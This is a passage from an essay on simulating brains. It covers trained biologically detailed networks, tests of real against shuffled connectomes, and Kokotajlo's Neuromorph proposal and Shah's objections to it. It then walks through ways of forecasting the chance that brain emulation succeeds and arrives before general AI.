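Chen and colleagues kept the wiring closer to biology and trained the connection strengths instead. Their model has 51,978 point neurons of 111 types, each type fitted to a recorded cell. The neurons are arranged in layers like those of mouse cortex and connect mostly to their neighbours. Another 17,400 filters imitate the cells that pass signals from the eye to the cortex. The researchers chose a group of 30 neurons for each possible answer to a task, and the network's decision was the answer whose group fired most.

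Gradient descent could change a synapse's strength but could not add synapses or turn an excitatory synapse into an inhibitory one. After training on all five tasks together, the network averaged 94.28% accuracy.

| Task | Network | Mice in similar experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Telling apart slightly different stripe directions | 93.2% | about 83% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 92.1% | – |
| Noticing a changed natural image | 92.1% | about 73–77% |
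| Noticing a changed stripe pattern | 94.6% | about 60% |
| Judging whether more cues came from left or right | 99.3% | about 85% |

The mice had to cope with longer delays, so the comparison favors the network. It also doesn't show whether the network could learn a sixth skill without losing the other five. Conventional image-recognition networks did better on clean digits, but the cortex model was much better at handling noise that was not in its training data.

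*Jaxley* extends this kind of training to neurons with branches and ion channels. Its digit-reading network scored 94.2%, slightly below an ordinary network with the same number of units in its middle layer. Spaun scored about the same in 2012, and ordinary networks have long exceeded 99% on these images. In other tests, a network of 20 neurons learned to judge whether a noisy half-second signal averaged above or below zero, and was right in 99.9% of 1,000 trials. A network of 50 neurons learned to report whether two inputs separated by a delay were the same.

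Biological detail therefore doesn't prevent training, but it hasn't improved accuracy at recognizing digits, and it requires more computation. Simulating a fifth of a second of activity in a network of 2,000 branched neurons and a million synapses took 21 seconds on one graphics processor. Calculating a single adjustment to the network's 3.2 million parameters took 144 seconds. Doing so by changing the parameters one at a time would have taken more than two years.

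### Whether the real wiring helps

If a brain's wiring makes learning easier, a network with the real wiring should learn faster or better than one with shuffled wiring. Tests of this have given mixed results, which depend on what the shuffling leaves intact.

Chen and colleagues found that the layout of the cortex clearly helped their model learn. The model came close to its best performance after four passes through the training data. It learned much more slowly and ended at a lower accuracy when its layered, mostly local connections were replaced with the same number of random ones. Replacing the 111 neuron types with two generic ones did less harm. The measured synaptic strengths helped only early in training, since a network that began with random strengths eventually caught up.

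Networks with unrealistic wiring can do better than one with the fly's real wiring. In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) passed images through a model of the fly's eye and let the signals spread through the connectome for three steps. An output unit then read the average activity of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells. Training could weaken a connection but not raise its strength above its synapse count. The network told circles from stars 64% of the time, compared with 70% for freely rewired networks and 50% for guessing.

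The real wiring did beat shuffled versions that kept the lengths of the fly's connections, and Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient for the amount of wiring it uses. However, one kind of random network scored higher with the same total length of wiring and longer connections on average. Long connections have an advantage when a signal has only three steps to cross the brain, so a test with more steps might narrow the gap. A fly also has to grow and feed its wiring, whereas a simulation doesn't, so copying the fly's economical layout may restrict a program unnecessarily.

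Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, tested fly wiring with artificial evolution instead of gradient descent. Park compressed the connectome into 512 groups of neurons and 1,000 Kenyon cells, and used it as the brain of simulated animals that searched for food. In some worlds, the food could be poisonous or a predator chased the animals. Each population of 512 animals evolved for 600 generations, with mutations to connections, learning rates and other properties.

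By the end, animals with shuffled wiring were ahead of those with the fly's wiring. The shuffling created shortcuts from smell to movement. About 10.7% of the smell neurons' output went straight to neurons that control movement, compared with 0.012% in the real connectome. When Park kept the real connections at this boundary and shuffled only the interior, the real and shuffled networks scored about the same on average. Adding shortcuts to the real wiring raised its score in all ten repetitions.

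The animals' success therefore depended largely on a quick route from smell to action. Anyone trying to evolve intelligence faces the same problem, because the search keeps whatever scores best in its environment, and simple solutions score well when that environment is simple.

The choice of parameters can also decide such a comparison. Modellers often adjust the unmeasured values until the real wiring works, then give the same values to the shuffled networks. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, shows how this favours the real wiring. Liu built a mushroom body model from measured connections and used a dopamine rule like the one above to train it on 60 odours in sequence, each paired with reward or punishment.

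With the usual procedure, the real wiring from Kenyon cells to output neurons scored 9 percentage points higher on odour memory than a shuffled version. It kept that lead when Liu tuned each network separately. When Liu kept the tuning within limits suggested by biological data, the real wiring scored 9 points lower than the shuffled version.

Most of the reversal came from the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to a particular subtype. Imaging of live flies implies that this share is about 44%. Near that value, the real wiring met the criterion for learning in only 1 of 120 parameter settings, and its memory was close to chance. Two kinds of shuffled network met the criterion in 34% and 28% of settings. Since real flies learn odours well, the model probably lacks a mechanism or reads its outputs wrongly, though the imaging may not match the task. This is one of the best-understood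 learning circuits in any animal, so the failure is a bad sign for simulating learning in the cortex, where researchers know much less about the rules.

Other features of the wiring did help. In Liu's model, keeping the dopamine neurons for reward and punishment separate improved learning under every procedure. In a model of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, the real wiring could store a direction in darkness in 42% of parameter settings, while fully rewired circuits could not do so in any of 400.

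Training may reduce such differences. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with a trained model of this 434-neuron circuit. The model's median error in holding a direction was 1.7 degrees, smaller than in 29 of 30 networks with randomly shuffled wiring. But when the shuffling preserved each neuron's number of connections, the real wiring beat only 24 of 30 shuffled networks, which could easily be luck.

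Minnick and colleagues found a large gap between real and shuffled wiring in their simulated flies, but this result also calls for some caution because both networks used the same neuron values. The broad layout of a brain seems worth copying. There is much weaker evidence that a builder needs to copy each neuron's exact partners, at least for simple tasks.

### Neuromorph and its budget

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, proposed a project that would do without most of the missing biology. He called it Neuromorph, and it is a worked example of searching over brain-like designs. It has four steps:

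1. Scan a human brain as well as current technology allows.
2. Build a simulation that resembles the scan, and fill in the remaining details at random within biologically plausible limits.
3. Run it for a simulated year in a virtual body and environment to see whether it learns anything useful.
4. Vary the parameters, the rules and the starting conditions, and repeat for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

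The budget comes from a thought experiment about having a trillion times more computing power. Kokotajlo assumed Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with a single compartment, which take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a human brain. One simulated year then takes:

10¹⁷ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

He put this at 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives a total of:

10²⁵ × 10⁵ × 10⁵ = 10³⁵ FLOP

The multiplication is correct, and his higher figure leaves a threefold margin. El Capitan would need almost two billion years for the whole search, but at peak speed it could simulate one year of a single candidate in about 22 days. At the 1% efficiency of the LineShine simulation, that would take six years. Somebody could therefore test a shorter version of the first three steps today.

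The total uses the plausible assumptions that require the least computation. It leaves out the synapses and assumes one year is enough. The table shows how many candidates 10³⁵ FLOP would cover under other assumptions, using the computing estimates from earlier sections.

| What each candidate includes | FLOP per candidate | Number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 30 billion |
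| The same, with synapses updated every 0.1 ms | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 billion |
| Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, 15 years | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 billion |
| Neurons with hundreds of compartments, 1 year | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 million |
| Neurons with hundreds of compartments, 15 years | 5 × 10²⁹ | 200,000 |

Running each candidate for only one year is a serious weakness in the plan. A human one-year-old can't yet do most of the cognitive tasks that define general intelligence, so researchers would have to choose among infants without knowing whether the best of them would grow into capable adults. Running every candidate for 15 years would remove the problem but cut the number of candidates by a factor of 15.

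The total also doesn't show how long the simulation would take. Each generation has to finish before the next can start, so 100,000 generations of one year each take 100,000 simulated years. At real speed, five years would be enough for only five generations, so finishing them all in that time would require each brain to run 20,000 times faster. In Kokotajlo's thought experiment, computers are fast enough to do this. In practice, most extra computing power comes from adding processors, which would allow more brains per generation but not nearly enough generations.

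Kokotajlo suggested using gradient descent to guide the search. According to *Jaxley*, calculating the gradient takes 3 to 20 times as much computation as the simulation itself, which would be feasible with fewer candidates. The length of the run is a bigger obstacle. Working backwards through a year-long run means tracking the effects of small changes over 32 million seconds, and in a chaotic network those effects quickly grow too large to be useful. The search would probably have to rely on mutation and selection instead.

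Selection provides little information for setting a brain's parameters. Suppose each generation kept only the best of its 100,000 brains. Identifying one brain out of 100,000 provides at most:

log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits

Over the whole search that comes to 1.7 million bits, enough to set about 200,000 numbers to eight-bit precision. A human brain has over 100 trillion synapses, and even the full ranking of every generation would provide only about one bit for every 660 of them. The search could tune the rules by which a brain grows and learns, but the synapses would have to change through plasticity during each simulated life. Neuromorph therefore still needs a plasticity rule that works, but would look for it by search instead of measuring it.

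*Jaxley* gives a small example of how selection works poorly with many parameters. With 19 parameters in one neuron, a genetic algorithm, which mutates and selects candidate settings, needed about ten times as many simulations as gradient descent. With 1,390 parameters, its error after 500 rounds was still about 100 times larger than the error gradient descent reached within 100 rounds.

### The argument over the worm

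Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a search like this should already have produced a worm. He gave each of the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* the same 1.2 million FLOP/s and let each simulated worm live for a day:

302 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 86,400 × 100 generations × 100 worms ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

At the prices of the time, that would have cost about $3. That figure is correct, but the search has a million times fewer candidates than Neuromorph's. A search with 100,000 generations of 100,000 worms would have cost about $3 million, which a large laboratory could still afford.

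Kokotajlo replied that Neuromorph's goal is competence, so the result need not resemble the person scanned or even seem human. Researchers who model worms usually want to model the worm accurately. They may never have used much computing power to search for any network of that size that can do what worms do. Shah answered that he wasn't asking for a copy either, only for something as impressive as a worm. He also noted that researchers used a genetic algorithm to set a worm model's parameters in 2005, though probably with far less computation.

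Later results mostly support Kokotajlo's distinction between competence and copying. BAAIWorm can crawl towards an attractive chemical with fewer than half of the worm's neurons, and Minnick and colleagues' simulated flies found odours despite unrealistic activity in their smell circuits. In Liu's main test, the model learned well with 95 of 200 parameter settings, but most of those 95 produced a mix of active cells that conflicts with the imaging data. Researchers seeking only competence could still use those settings, though they would have to reject them for a faithful copy.

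But giving up on copying weakens the original reason for optimism, which is that human brains are intelligent. The further a search moves from human biology, the less we can infer from this fact about its chances, and the more Neuromorph becomes ordinary artificial evolution with an expensive starting point. In Park's experiment, the closest small-scale test so far, the fly's interior wiring gave no clear advantage over a shuffled version.

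Kokotajlo also suggested that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than people. Every worm has the same 302 neurons in the same places, so its genes could specify each neuron individually. The human genome is much too small to do this for 86 billion neurons, so it must rely on rules that cover large groups. Shah thought this could be true but gave it little weight. A worm's genes might mostly determine its wiring, which modellers already know, while human genes might build in expectations about the world that nobody knows how to program. Even if worms were 100 times harder, his search would cost only $300.

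Some evidence supports Kokotajlo's suggestion. Simple models have worked better for the fly than for the worm, which has smooth voltage changes and many neuropeptides. The cortex model of Chen and colleagues also lost only a little accuracy when it had two neuron types instead of 111. But the suggestion is a better explanation for why nobody has copied a worm than for why nobody has evolved an equally capable network, because a search that selects only for competence can ignore the peculiarities of each worm neuron.

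### What the scan leaves open

Shah's broader objection was that Neuromorph leaves too much unspecified. He gave several examples:

- Is a random network with the right average number of connections good enough, or does the wiring have to be more precise?
- Which neurons should receive input from the senses, and how should they connect to the rest?
- Which hormones and parts of the body should the simulation include?
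- Does generating a new brain require simulating how genes build one?
- Should the brain start out like a baby's or an adult's?

Shah expected the simulation to produce noise forever if the builders simply guess, and expected them to run out of computing power if they search over all the possibilities. He argued that a project like this contains many details, that some will be extremely difficult, and that researchers find out which only by trying. He did not claim that any particular item on his list would make the project fail.

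Ten independent choices with ten options each already give 10¹⁰ combinations, as many as Neuromorph would test. Evolution doesn't have to try every combination, but it needs partial success to score better than complete failure. If a brain produces noise until nine of the ten choices are right, the search has almost nothing to guide it.

Choosing what age of brain to scan for a simulation is difficult. Scanning an adult would capture wiring shaped by decades of one person's experience. If the builders then filled in the synaptic strengths at random, they would have an adult's pattern of connections without the skills that go with it. Such a brain might learn worse than a newborn's because its wiring would lack the flexibility of early development. Scanning an infant would avoid this problem, but the simulation would then have to include growth.

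Kokotajlo answered that many imperfect neural network designs still learn something. He expected that after a few generations the search would produce brains about as good as ordinary artificial networks of the same size, and then better ones. He argued that ordinary designs are so simple that something similar should turn up among the candidates.

Most of the training results fit this, but the random networks of Chen and colleagues and the rewired fly brains of Correig-Fraga and colleagues all learned by gradient descent, which calculates which way each connection should change. A local plasticity rule provides much less guidance, and Liu's model shows how easily such a rule can fail when a single biological value changes.

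Park's animals are better evidence for Kokotajlo's position, since they improved through mutation and selection and had plastic synapses of their own. But Park greatly simplified the problem by giving them brains of about 1,500 units that began with known pathways to the neurons for walking and turning and a built-in feeding reflex. Park had in effect answered most of Shah's questions before the search began. Someone would have to do the same for a human brain, where the answers are mostly unknown.

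Kokotajlo still gave Neuromorph a better than even chance of success within its budget, though he was very unsure and said that Shah's objections had lowered his estimate. Even the lowered estimate seems too optimistic. The evidence supports his claim that brain-like networks can become competent at simple tasks without being accurate models of the brain, but it gives much less support to the claim that selection after one simulated year could find the plasticity rules for general intelligence.

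### Noise, a plateau or general competence

A project like Neuromorph could never produce anything but noise, plateau at the level of an ordinary neural network, or produce general competence. The builders would need a different test for each outcome, because a bad decoder, a weak task or too short a run can make one outcome look like another.

With permanent noise, the network falls silent, fires constantly or produces activity that has no useful relation to its input. Scores stay at chance from one generation to the next. Before giving up, the builders should train a decoder on all the neurons. If the decoder does well, as it did with the untrained cortex model, information is reaching the network but the network can't use it. They could then apply gradient descent to a small part of the simulation. If that part learns, the plasticity rule is probably at fault. If it doesn't, they should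 look at the inputs, the wiring or the neurons themselves. None of these tests can show that the noise is permanent, since the next candidate might work, so in practice when the builders stop would depend on their budget.

A plateau is harder to recognise because the simulation does learn. To detect it, researchers would compare the simulation with an ordinary network that has as many adjustable connections and is trained on the same experience. They should also compare it with a shuffled version of the simulated brain, tuned as carefully as the original. If all three perform equally well, the biological detail has added computation without improving performance. In digit recognition, detailed networks have so far performed as well as ordinary networks or slightly worse.

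In a year, a simulated brain that took in three words every second without sleeping would receive about 100 million words, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. An ordinary network of any size would probably be a poor language model after so little text, and so would a simulated brain that learned no more efficiently. Kokotajlo thought that even a plateau would be impressive, because an ordinary network the size of a human brain would be larger than GPT-3, but this reasoning leaves out the difference in training data.

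To test for general competence, the builders should choose new tasks after the search has ended, leave the decoder unchanged and let the simulation learn through its own plasticity. A generally competent simulation would learn them with about as much practice as a person needs, keep its old skills and use them to learn faster. A useful control is to repeat the tests with the plasticity switched off. If the scores hardly change, the search has built in a set of skills, as evolution does with an insect's reflexes, and the simulation will fail on problems that those skills don't cover.

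Researchers could run all of these tests on a worm or fly first. A search with Neuromorph's number of candidates is feasible for a worm, which doesn't take years to mature. If the search produced simulated animals that learned new tasks and beat equally well-tuned shuffled networks, that would be the first real evidence for the proposal. If a well-funded search produced only noise, Shah's worry about unspecified details would look much stronger, because a human brain has many more of them.

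## Turning listed failure modes into a probability

To turn a list of failure modes into a probability of success, a forecaster first has to say which project they mean, what counts as success and by what date. For example, a 2% chance of a human brain emulation by 2040 is consistent with a 50% chance that one ever works.

### The record of earlier projects

One method is to count how often similar projects have succeeded. The two obvious cases for large brain simulations are the Blue Brain Project and the European Union's Human Brain Project.

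Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, said in a 2009 talk that a detailed simulation of a human brain was possible within ten years. The Human Brain Project took up related goals in 2013, with a planned budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade, according to Schons. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million, without simulating a human brain in anything like the detail Markram had in mind. Schons says that Blue Brain produced useful tools and data, but that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected". One of its larger models has 4.2 million rat neurons. Schons describes this as less than 10% of a rat's brain, and it is about 2% based on his other figures.

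A common way to turn such a record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is:

1 / (n + 2)

That gives 33% after one failure and 25% after two. Most of the 25% comes from the starting assumption. Even if such projects succeeded 78% of the time, two in a row would still fail in about 5% of cases:

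(1 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.05

The two projects also shared people and goals, so they count as fewer than two independent failures. Neither tried to develop a simulated brain to the point of general intelligence. Their record is a good reason to distrust a ten-year schedule from people who want to build a simulated brain, but it is weak evidence about whether the idea can work.

Adding more cases means deciding which projects are similar. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, compares brain scanning to the Human Genome Project, because both scale up a known measurement. He doesn't think anyone can find a similar comparison for turning scans into a working model. Researchers will learn what kind of problem that is only by working on it, which will be too late for a comparison to help with a forecast. Schons adds that conditions have changed since 2005, when there was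 no computational model even of a worm.

### Multiplying the stages

With so few precedents, a forecaster can divide the project into stages and estimate each one. The probability of success is then:

P(success) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × …

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier stages having gone well. The numbers below are illustrative and apply to a generic brain simulation.

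| Stage, if all earlier stages succeed | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can run the model for long enough | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Researchers can measure enough of a brain | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| They find workable values for the rest | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| The simulation learns | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Learning continues to about human level | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **All five** | **5%** | **26%** |

The entries in the pessimistic column combine to about a one-in-twenty chance of success, though none is extreme. In the optimistic column, each stage has a better than two-in-three chance of success, but the project as a whole still probably fails.

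The table also shows where more confidence would raise the total most. Raising the pessimistic estimate for parameters from 0.4 to 0.5 lifts the total from 5.4% to 6.75%, while raising the estimate for computing from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 6%. On these estimates, better computers would therefore raise the total only slightly, unless the extra computing power also made the later stages easier.

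Suppose a forecaster thinks the two columns are equally likely to be right. The correct estimate is then the average of the two products, or 15.7%. Averaging each row first and then multiplying gives 12.8%. The second method treats the choice between the optimistic and pessimistic figures as independent at each stage, but whatever makes one stage easier than expected will often make others easier too.

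### Dependent stages and the multiple-stage fallacy

A larger error comes from leaving out the conditions. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of measuring enough of a brain. If they do, they have a 60% chance of finding workable parameters, and if they don't, a 10% chance. The overall chance of finding the parameters is:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35

The chance that both stages succeed is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Multiplying the chance of good measurements by the overall figure of 35% instead gives 0.5 × 0.35 = 17.5%, which is too low.

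Dependence can also make an estimate too high. Today's computers can run a whole brain's worth of point neurons, so a forecaster might give the computing stage 0.99. They might then give the learning stage 0.8 because they have a much more detailed model in mind. No single project has both advantages, so the forecaster has to choose a level of detail first and use it in every row.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls one misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. His accusation is that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. They hesitate to give any step a probability near 1, they forget how much success at one step should raise their confidence in the next, and they overlook ways to skip a step. The best-known example is from August 2015, when the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination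 into six stages and gave him about an even chance at each:

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

Trump won the nomination. One outcome can't prove that a low probability was wrong, but a candidate who survives the first three stages is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chances in each of the last three should have been well above 50%.

A project that needs five things really is less likely to succeed than one that needs only one of them. Judging the project as a whole doesn't remove any of these requirements, and it may lead a forecaster to forget some. The problem with splitting a project into stages is careless conditioning, which a forecaster can check for. If a stage has a probability of 0.5, splitting it into two equally hard halves should give each half about 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5. A forecaster who looks at the halves separately and gives each 0.6 has cut the stage's probability to 0.36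 without learning anything new. Either the first estimate was too high or the second is too low, and the forecaster needs to work out which.

For brain simulation, the accusation applies most strongly to the link between measurement and parameters, because anyone who had measured a brain well enough would already know many of the missing parameter values. It applies less to learning, because a wiring map doesn't contain the rules of plasticity.

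### Fault trees and alternative routes

Unlike a chain of stages, a fault tree can include more than one way past an obstacle. Engineers often use fault trees to assess aircraft and nuclear plants. They start with a failure and ask what could cause it directly, then ask the same about each cause until they reach events simple enough to assign a probability to.

Two kinds of junction connect the events. At an OR junction, any one of the causes is enough to produce the failure. At an AND junction, all of them have to happen. If the causes are independent, the probabilities are:

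OR: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

AND: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The five stages above form an OR junction, since failure at any one of them ends the project. Setting the parameters is different, because researchers can borrow values from similar cells, fit the model to recordings or train it on a task. The project gets stuck only if all three fail. With illustrative failure probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, that gives:

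0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 50%

Three methods that will each probably fail therefore give about an even chance together. But this depends on their failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose there is also a 30% chance that the brain relies on some signal missing from the model's equations, as the worm seems to rely on neuropeptides. No choice of parameters could properly make up for the missing signal, so all three methods would fail at once. The total becomes:

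0.3 + 0.7 × 0.504 ≈ 65%

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It is a particular danger when a forecaster counts alternative routes to the same goal. Copying a person, building a generic brain and searching over designs are three routes to a generally intelligent simulation. If each had a 5.4% chance and nothing in common, at least one would succeed with a probability of:

1 − (1 − 0.054)³ ≈ 15%

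If the three routes shared every obstacle, the probability would again be 5.4%. The real figure should lie between the two estimates, probably nearer the lower one, because all three routes need sufficiently detailed neuron models and some form of plasticity that works.

Fault trees can also identify single events that would make a whole project fail. In a project to simulate a generic brain, a wrong plasticity rule is one such event. If the project also searches for rules by trial and error, it fails this way only if the biologists get the rule wrong and the search doesn't find the right one. This is a stronger reason to combine the approaches than to expect either to work alone.

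A tree covers only the failures someone has listed, so the forecaster still needs to reserve some probability for unlisted ones.

### Running the forecast 100,000 times

The methods so far use one number for each stage. Sandberg used ranges instead, for a project that copies a human brain. A Monte Carlo model like his draws a random value for each unknown, calculates the outcome, and repeats this many times. Each of his 100,000 runs worked as follows:

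1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. The values centre on detailed electrical models of neurons, and the level sets the computing requirement.
2. Draw a budget for the computer between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a curve for the future price of computing, based on historical data, and find the year when the budget first covers the requirement.
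4. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious scanning research begins. Scanning then takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten. The time needed to turn scans into a working model has a standard deviation of 30 years.
5. Take the latest of the three dates, for hardware, scanning and neuroscience, as the year of the first emulation.

Sandberg ran the model with two sets of historical computing prices. He used the older set, from the economist William Nordhaus, in the first versions of the paper.

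| | Newer price data | Older price data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware never becomes good enough | 20% of runs | 51% of runs |
| Median year of arrival in the other runs | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Hardware arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |

With the older data, emulation looks less likely but has an earlier median arrival date, because the median covers only runs in which an emulation arrives. If computing stops improving early, the runs that would have succeeded late never succeed, leaving only the early successes. Someone who quotes only the median could therefore mistake worse prospects for better ones. Across all runs, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is about 40% with the newer data and between 25% and 37% with the older data.

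Even the 40% assumes that emulation is possible in principle. Sandberg leaves out the chance that brains are not computable, or that scans can't capture what matters, because he thinks nobody can estimate it. For a reader who gives emulation a 50% chance of being possible in principle, the 40% falls to 20%. Sandberg also calculates that some runs would need more electricity than the world generates, but doesn't count this as a failure because the model leaves out the price of energy.

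The computing curves are the weakest part. *Computing cost floor soon*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, objects to an early version because its computing costs, relative to the money a project could ever have, approach a permanent floor by about 2040. The later version has almost the opposite problem, with a 90% interval for computing power per dollar in 2100 that spans 37 orders of magnitude and reaches about 3 × 10⁵² instructions per second. Sandberg himself cites a physical limit of about 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram of matter, so at one instruction per bit, a dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of matter computing at that limit.

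He describes the model as little more than a combination of his own guesses, and running it 100,000 times makes the arithmetic accurate without improving the guesses. But the model does show which guess matters, and why signs of progress can mislead. Working emulations of small animals should appear years before a human one if hardware is the last obstacle, but if neuroscience is, the field could seem stuck for decades and then advance suddenly. The fact that no one has emulated a worm yet is therefore stronger evidence against early success than against eventual success.

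### Asking neuroscientists

Another way to estimate the probabilities is to ask neuroscientists. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of*, surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 were invited because they had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 because they were listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. The response rates were 12% and 7% respectively, and about three quarters of those who began the survey finished it.

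The survey defined a whole brain emulation as a digital brain whose behaviour is indistinguishable from the original's. Respondents considered a case in which researchers had preserved an animal's brain and mapped it in detail, but had recordings only from other animals of its species. They gave a median probability of 40% that researchers could in theory use this data to make an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% when researchers also had detailed recordings from the same animal.

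Respondents also gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that an emulation would exist. The medians were:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human dates are less precise than they look because respondents had to choose from a fixed list, which went from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of 2125 therefore means some time in the early or middle part of the next century.

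The medians also hide disagreement. On an easier question, whether a well-preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so the median falls in the gap between them. Respondents who considered themselves experts on memory answered much as the others did. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that people's estimates were most strongly linked to what they expected their colleagues to say, which suggests that many didn't realise how divided the field was.

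These figures can't go straight into the table of stages. "Could in theory" leaves out money, time and human error, so 62% is closer to an upper bound than a forecast for a project that copies a particular brain. It isn't an upper bound for a generic brain, which doesn't need anybody's memories. The answers also fit together poorly. The typical respondent gave a human emulation a 50% chance by 2125 but gave only 40% to the method that doesn't need recordings from the individual, even though detailed recordings of a whole living human brain may never be possible.

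A second survey, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025), covers people with more at stake, those who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Of the 46 invited, 22 replied. They gave an average probability of 62% that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025, compared with 53% for repair by molecular machines and 23% for more conventional repair of cells.

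Both surveys produced the number 62% by coincidence. The second figure is a mean, which a few very confident people can raise more easily than a median. Respondents were also told to suppose that technology had advanced as far as it ever would and that the preserved bodies had survived until then, and reviving a single person would count as success. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that people in this field are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists. The result shows what committed supporters believe, and even they leave more than a one-in-three chance that emulation never works for anyone already preserved.

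### Three forecasts for a trillion times more computing

*Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, the 2021 post in which Daniel Kokotajlo proposed Neuromorph, imagines a world that suddenly has a trillion times more computing power. With that much compute, the first row of the illustrative table would rise to 1, and the totals would rise to 6% and 27%. Anyone who expects success has to assign much higher probabilities to the other four stages, averaging about 0.84 each for a total of 50% and nearly 0.99 each for 95%.

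Nathan Helm-Burger, the former neuroscientist who costed the training of half a neocortex, did give 95%. He was thinking of the Blue Brain model, scaled up and run on the imagined computers. His main reason was that he had read many of the project's papers and was 97% confident that the model already contained whatever makes the human brain generally intelligent. If that is a requirement for success, everything else must have a probability of:

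0.95 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 98%

"Everything else" includes adapting a rodent model to human neurons, connecting it to senses and a body, and getting it to learn for years without becoming unstable. Helm-Burger knew the model had never performed a realistic task. When Kokotajlo asked him to list the ways it might fail and how likely each was, he replied that he had not yet thought hard about them. His estimate therefore rests on how complete the model's list of parts is, and hardly at all on evidence that the parts work together.

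His views on simpler models were also unsettled. In an earlier comment he suggested that Nengo, a simulator for spiking networks, might reach general intelligence with much less than a trillion times more computing. He later gave spiking networks only about a 5% chance of doing so with the full trillionfold increase.

Kokotajlo put Neuromorph's chance of success at "more than 50%", though he thought it the least likely to succeed of the five projects he had imagined. His confidence came from how readily neural networks learn and how many candidates the search could try. He also had a lower standard for success. He expected the winning candidate to be probably no smarter than a person, but capable enough to count as transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Shah's objections led him to lower the estimate, but he didn't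 give a new number.

Shah expected both projects to fail. He objected to Neuromorph's unspecified details and pointed out that Blue Brain seemed to be aiming at a rodent brain. He added that needing a trillion times more computing to match a mouse would fit his own views quite well. He based his prediction mostly on the general pattern that complicated projects meet unexpected obstacles, so good answers to his individual examples would barely have changed his mind. Changing it would have taken a strong argument against the pattern itself or a working project.

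Shah's prediction fits the later evidence best. Liu's model of the fly's smell memory failed on a detail that looked minor in advance, and so did the simulated fly's odour circuit. But Shah's reasoning would apply to almost any ambitious project, including some that succeeded, and he gave no probability that could be scored later. Kokotajlo suggested to Shah that they bet on whether a network of 302 neurons could do what a worm does. Shah was willing if they could agree on terms and someone else settled the bet, but he didn't think reading the worm literature was worth his time.

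### Too late to matter

A brain simulation could also work and still disappoint its backers, because another kind of AI got there first. This needs its own probability. For the scientific question of whether a simulated brain can be intelligent, arriving second is still a success. For someone who wants the simulation to affect how AI develops, the relevant figure is:

P(matters) = P(works) × P(arrives in time, given that it works)

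With the optimistic 26% and an illustrative one-in-ten chance of arriving in time, this comes to 2.6%.

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence and whether its arrival would matter. Its author expects general AI by about 2046. The surveyed neuroscientists' median answers put the chance of a human emulation by 2075 at only 10%. In Sandberg's model, 2.4% of the successful runs finish before 2040. A generic brain or a search might avoid some of the scanning, but neither has a credible schedule that is much faster.

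General AI could also speed up brain research by taking over proofreading and designing experiments, which would make emulation more likely to work eventually, though less likely to matter. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an emulation would still take at least six months after general AI arrives, and more realistically over a year. Researchers would have to work out how neurons change over time, test the results on a mouse and only then scan a person, and they can't do much of this in parallel. A generic brain would also need 15 years of childhood experience, which would take another three years at five times real speed, the memo's rough estimate of the practical limit.

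Cost would be a further disadvantage. The memo's central estimate is that one emulation needs 20,000 high-end graphics processors at $2 an hour each:

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour

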